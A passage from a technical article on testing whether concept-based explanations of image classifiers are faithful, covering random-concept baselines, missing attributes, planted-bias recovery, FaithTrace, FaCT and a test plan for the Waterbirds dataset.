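With enough attributes, a fit can reproduce almost any output, whatever the attributes are named. Suppose a classifier has two numeric features and its logit is three times the first plus the second, so its weight vector is (3, 1). If two attributes have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), then twice the first attribute's score plus the second's reproduces the logit exactly, because 2(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). The attributes could be named "webbed feet" and "long beak" or anything else, and the fit would be the same. Any two directions that aren't parallel would work with suitable weights.

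Srivastava and colleagues prove the general version. They draw *k* concept directions at random in a feature space of *d* dimensions and approximate a linear classifier with weight vector *w* by a weighted sum of the *k* scores. The expected squared error is at most

$$\lambda_{max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad\text{for } k<d,$$

and zero once *k* reaches *d*. Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. On average, *k* random directions capture a share k/d of the squared length of *w*. PIM's embedding has 512 dimensions, so 200 random phrases, the number requested for Waterbirds, would capture 39 percent of any linear rule on it, and 512 would capture the whole rule. A fit to a small batch can be exact with far fewer, since it has to match only those pictures.

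Random directions can get a perfect completeness score. Once there are as many of them as dimensions, a decoder can recover the features exactly from the random scores, and all the errors in Kůr and colleagues' inequality are zero. They state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

Limiting the number of concepts makes their names matter more, but not always enough. The table shows percent accuracy with an average of five concepts per class. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model and uses CLIP to learn to score them. VLG-CBM also uses an object detector to locate each concept in the training pictures, and drops concepts the detector never finds.

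| Dataset and features | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, CLIP | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR100, CLIP | 29.5 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| Bird species, CLIP | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

On the ResNet-18 features, random concepts scored 15 points higher than LF-CBM, probably because those features already separate the species well. Using a short list of concepts therefore doesn't remove the need for the random-concept control.

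In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the GPT-3 descriptors in Menon and Vondrick's method with strings of random characters and words, such as "foot loud", but kept the class name in every prompt. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 57.34 percent with class names alone, 58.56 with GPT-3's descriptors and 58.57 with random ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over several versions of a prompt.

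The meaning of the words still had some effect, however. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole descriptor lists between classes, average accuracy fell to 55.03 percent. GPT-3's descriptors also changed more individual predictions than random ones did, even where they were less accurate overall. But on the bird-species benchmark, swapping the lists made almost no difference (52.52 against 52.47 percent), which casts doubt on explanations that depend on CLIP recognizing bird parts. Using only the best-matching descriptor, as DECIDER's explanations do, was less accurate than using the class name alone (54.74 against 55.01 percent over eleven benchmarks).

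These experiments measured how well CLIP classifies pictures, so they don't show how PIM would behave. To find out, a researcher can build 19 lists of random words with the same length, grouping and sentence template as the real list, retrain PIM on each, and repeat the fit. If names made no difference, the real list would have only a 5 percent chance of having the best held-out fit of the 20. A second control swaps the phrases for water birds with those for land birds.

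If an explanation beats these controls, some of its words carry information about the classifier's output. That information may still be indirect, for example if "webbed feet" scores high wherever there is water.

### Attributes missing from the list

A missing attribute can distort the weights of the attributes that are present. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, analyse this for concepts with a joint normal distribution. If the output depends on the known concepts with weights ψ_k and on the unknown ones with weights ψ_u, the best weights for the known concepts alone are

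$$\phi=\psi_k+B_{kk}^{-1}B_{ku}\,\psi_u$$

where B_kk holds the covariances among the known concepts and B_ku those between known and unknown ones. Suppose a classifier's logit is the beak score plus twice the water score, both scores have a variance of 1, and water isn't on the list. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the fit gives the beak a weight of 2. If the correlation is −0.5, the weight is 0, and a reader would conclude that the classifier ignores beaks. By their accuracy formula, the beak score alone would predict the classifier's label correctly 77 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

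They also propose a way to detect such gaps. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites features as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set, to find unnamed candidate concepts. They then compare these candidates with the named concepts, counting only directions that affect the prediction. A triple of concepts is "frustrated" when the signs of its pairwise alignments conflict, for instance when two named concepts oppose each other but an unnamed one aligns with both.

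In a test on gulls and terns, the conflict between "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" was larger when Parisini and colleagues left "solid wing pattern" off the list of concepts (p = 0.0488). This is weak evidence, because the comparison used ten cross-validation folds that share most of their training pictures, and the researchers had chosen three concepts they knew to conflict. The conflict score is also always zero for a linear two-class head, since every similarity is then 1 or −1 and the signs can't conflict, so they trained a small nonlinear network for the test. When the explanation comes from fitting weights to concepts, a simpler check is to add a background group and refit.

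### Recovery of a planted bias

With a natural classifier nobody knows the right explanation in advance. With a planted bias, the researcher does. Abid and colleagues' experiment, with 20 planted correlations and a control classifier, is a good model for the procedure:

1. Train several classifiers on data with a known shortcut, and several on the same data without it.
2. Check that the first group learned the shortcut, by removing it from test pictures and measuring the change in output.
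3. Run the explanation method on both groups with the same list and settings.
4. Count how often the shortcut comes out on top in each group.

A classifier may ignore an available shortcut, so the second step keeps an explanation method from being marked wrong for leaving that shortcut out. The control group reveals methods that name the shortcut whether or not the classifier uses it. Varying the strength of the correlation provides a further test, because the shortcut's fitted weight should grow with the classifier's measured reliance on it.

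DECIDER mostly explains errors as neglect of a concept, so its tests should also include a classifier deliberately made to neglect one. A classifier trained only on pictures where every cat's whiskers are hidden can't have learned to use them, so the method should report whiskers as neglected. It should not report this for a classifier that demonstrably responds to whiskers. A method that passes both tests can detect this kind of planted flaw. Natural flaws may be weaker, mixed with others or absent from the list of concepts, so passing doesn't prove that any particular explanation of a natural error is correct.

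### Intervention on the task classifier

The strongest test changes something and observes the task classifier's own output. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, introduced FaithTrace, which does this with small changes to the features. It learns an affine map from the classifier's features *z* to CLIP's space, as Hu and colleagues did. For a phrase *t*, it then finds the direction in feature space that most quickly raises the similarity between the mapped features and the phrase:

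$$v_t=\frac{1}{\|m\|}W^{\top}\left(\hat t-s\,\hat m\right),\qquad m=Wz+b$$

Here $\hat t$ and $\hat m$ are the text embedding and the mapped features, each scaled to length 1, and *s* is their cosine. The phrase's score is the directional derivative of the class logit g_c, meaning the rate at which the logit rises as the features move that way:

$$\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

Suppose W is the identity, b is zero, and the features are (1, 0). The phrases (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) match the picture equally well, each with a cosine of 0.6, but their directions are (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the head's weights for the class are (2, 0.5), the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so moving towards the first phrase supports the prediction and moving towards the second opposes it.

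FaithTrace ranks 130 candidate phrases for each picture. Of these, 100 come from a language model given only the class, and 30 come from a vision-language model given the picture as well. Yamauchi and colleagues compared FaithTrace with Text-To-Concept, which picks the phrases most similar to the mapped features, and with their earlier method, TEXTER. TEXTER synthesises an image of the features that matter most to the decision and picks the phrases most similar to that image. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

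| Method | Mean score of top phrase | Negative scores | Insertion, top three | Deletion, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithTrace | 0.161 | 4% | 0.087 | 0.193 |
| TEXTER | 0.062 | 31% | 0.016 | 0.093 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.024 | 44% | −0.009 | 0.049 |
| Random choice | −0.088 | 83% | −0.007 | 0.046 |

The first column can't show that FaithTrace is better, because FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest directional derivative and is then scored on that derivative. All the methods chose from the same candidates, so no other method could have scored higher. The same applies to its lead on misclassified pictures, where its top phrase averaged 0.227 and TEXTER's averaged 0.075.

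The scores of the other methods are more informative. In 44 percent of the pictures, the phrase that best matched the features pointed in a direction that lowered the predicted class's logit, so a good match with the picture is poor evidence of influence. Oddly, 83 percent of randomly chosen phrases had negative scores, even though language models had written all of them for the predicted class. CLIP's text embeddings lie apart from its image embeddings, so every phrase's direction may include a shared shift towards text in general that lowers the logit. Subtracting the average direction of all the phrases would test this.

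The insertion and deletion results are only partly circular. Yamauchi and colleagues moved the features by between 1 and 32 percent of their length, towards the phrase for insertion and away from it for deletion. They measured the change in a confidence score that compares the class with its strongest rival, and added up the changes over six steps. This differs from measuring the effect on the class's logit alone, because the steps are finite and a phrase can raise that logit but raise the rival's more. But FaithTrace had already selected the direction of the steps for its effect on the logit.

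The effects are also small, averaging 1.5 percentage points per step for insertion and 3.2 for deletion. Random phrases scored about a quarter as high as FaithTrace on deletion, even though their derivatives are negative, which implies that moving the features away from them should raise the class's logit. Some of the deletion score therefore seems to come from disturbing the features in any way.

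Two other results avoid this circularity. Yamauchi and colleagues moved a picture's features a long way along a phrase's direction, then synthesised images to match the result. For "vibrant blue plumage" the image showed blue, feather-like structures, which suggests that the direction has the right name. They also examined a jay that a classifier had labelled a little blue heron. FaithTrace picked "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of that heron show wetlands. Both results are encouraging but rest on a few examples judged by eye. Yamauchi and colleagues didn't plant a bias to see whether the method would find it, and they didn't change the jay's background to dry ground to see whether the label changed.

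### Models with exact concept contributions

A network can also use concepts in its own computation, so their contributions don't have to be estimated. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a B-cos network, which has no bias terms and whose output equals the input multiplied by a matrix that depends on the input. It inserts a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and lets the remaining layers use only the autoencoder's reconstruction. Each logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and ImageNet accuracy falls by less than 3 percent.

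Concept contributions can sum exactly to a logit without showing how much the logit would change if a concept were deleted. Suppose a logit is (a + b)², with a = 1 and b = 2. It splits exactly into a(a + b) = 3 and b(a + b) = 6, but deleting b lowers the logit from 9 to 1, a drop of 8 instead of 6. Kůr and colleagues show that contribution and deletion effect agree when the decoder and head are both linear, apart from a constant.

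Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran a deletion test, which removes concepts in order of importance and records how fast the logit and the accuracy fall. Ranking concepts by their method's contribution values produced steeper falls than ranking them by earlier importance estimates, such as saliency and Sobol indices. At one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. The contribution ranking still did better when the researchers protected those concepts from deletion.

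Concepts that are always active can't explain why the model got one picture wrong. Comparing two classes is more useful. When the model labelled a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for balls and jerseys contributed to both logits, while others contributed to only one. FaCT suits a team that can still choose its classifier, because its contributions are exact only for its own network. People or a labelling tool must also name the concepts, and the tool named one in this example "flexible".

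### Is matching the outputs enough?

People who debug classifiers may not need causal evidence. Distill-and-Compare and failure directions both gave useful results without access to a classifier's internals. Output tests also use real pictures, whereas interventions can create features that no real picture would have.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that two models can agree for different reasons, and the random-concept results show how easily this happens. Yamauchi and colleagues criticize similarity in CLIP's space as only correlational. In practice, an unfaithful explanation can waste a team's work. If the team collects pictures with clear whiskers when the sofa caused the errors, the errors will remain.

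The kind of evidence a team needs depends on whether its next step relies on knowing the cause of the errors. If the classifier often fails on pictures of white cats on grass, collecting more of them is sound advice whatever the reason, and held-out outputs can establish how often it fails. Advice to collect more pictures with visible whiskers is sound only if the classifier underuses whiskers, which requires evidence from the classifier itself. A team can also test the advice directly by retraining once with the recommended pictures and once with the same number of random ones. This shows whether the recommended pictures help, but not whether they help for the reason given in the explanation.

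### A test plan for Waterbirds

Suppose a fit suggests that a classifier mislabels water birds on land because it gives too much weight to the background and too little to the birds' feet. DECIDER's published list describes only the bird, so this plan has groups for beak, feet, wings, plumage and body shape, and adds a background group for each class. The team should settle the groups, prompts and thresholds before fitting any weights. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and a team can choose others before that point.

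The fit uses mean aggregation, an intercept and at least 100 labelled pictures of each combination of bird and background. The same number of each is held out. None of these pictures may come from the training set. The leading group is the one whose weight change moves the logits most, on average, in the held-out pictures. Retraining PIM dozens of times is feasible because 200 passes through 4,795 pictures take fewer steps than one pass through ImageNet.

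The Waterbirds dataset suits interventions because each picture is a bird pasted onto a separate background, and the original bird photographs come with marked leg positions. Before the main tests, PIM's background score must rise when water replaces land, and its feet score must fall when someone paints over the legs. If either check fails, that score doesn't measure what its name suggests, and the main tests don't go ahead.

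| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fit | In all four combinations, KL divergence is at most half that of a fit with intercepts only, and the model reproduces 70% of the classifier's errors | Any combination misses either mark |
| Stability | Background leads in at least 16 of 20 refits with new samples, seeds and wording | It leads in 15 or fewer |
| Random attributes | The real list has a lower held-out KL divergence than all 19 random lists | Any random list does as well |
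| Planted bias | Background leads for at least 8 of 10 classifiers trained on matching backgrounds and at most 2 of 10 trained on random ones | Either count misses its mark |
| Background swap | Moving mislabelled water birds from land to water corrects at least half of them, and at least 30 points more than moving them to other land | Either figure is lower |
| Hidden feet | Painting over the legs changes the average probability no more than painting over an equal area of background, with the 95% interval for the difference within ±0.05 | The interval extends beyond ±0.05 |

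The control in the background swap accounts for traces left by the pasting. Unlike the other tests, the last one should show no effect if the classifier neglects the concept. A wide interval therefore does not show neglect, even if it includes zero.

If the explanation fails any of the first three tests, the team shouldn't report the weights as an explanation. If it passes the first four but fails the background swap, the team can report that the background group helps predict the classifier's outputs, but not that the background caused the errors. If only the swap succeeds, the finding about the background still holds, but the evidence for it comes from the experiment, not the fit. The claim about feet also needs the last test. Passing it would show only that the classifier ignores feet, not that using them would have corrected the errors. The team can also run the published bird-only list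 through the same tests, though it will fail the planted-bias test because it has no background group.
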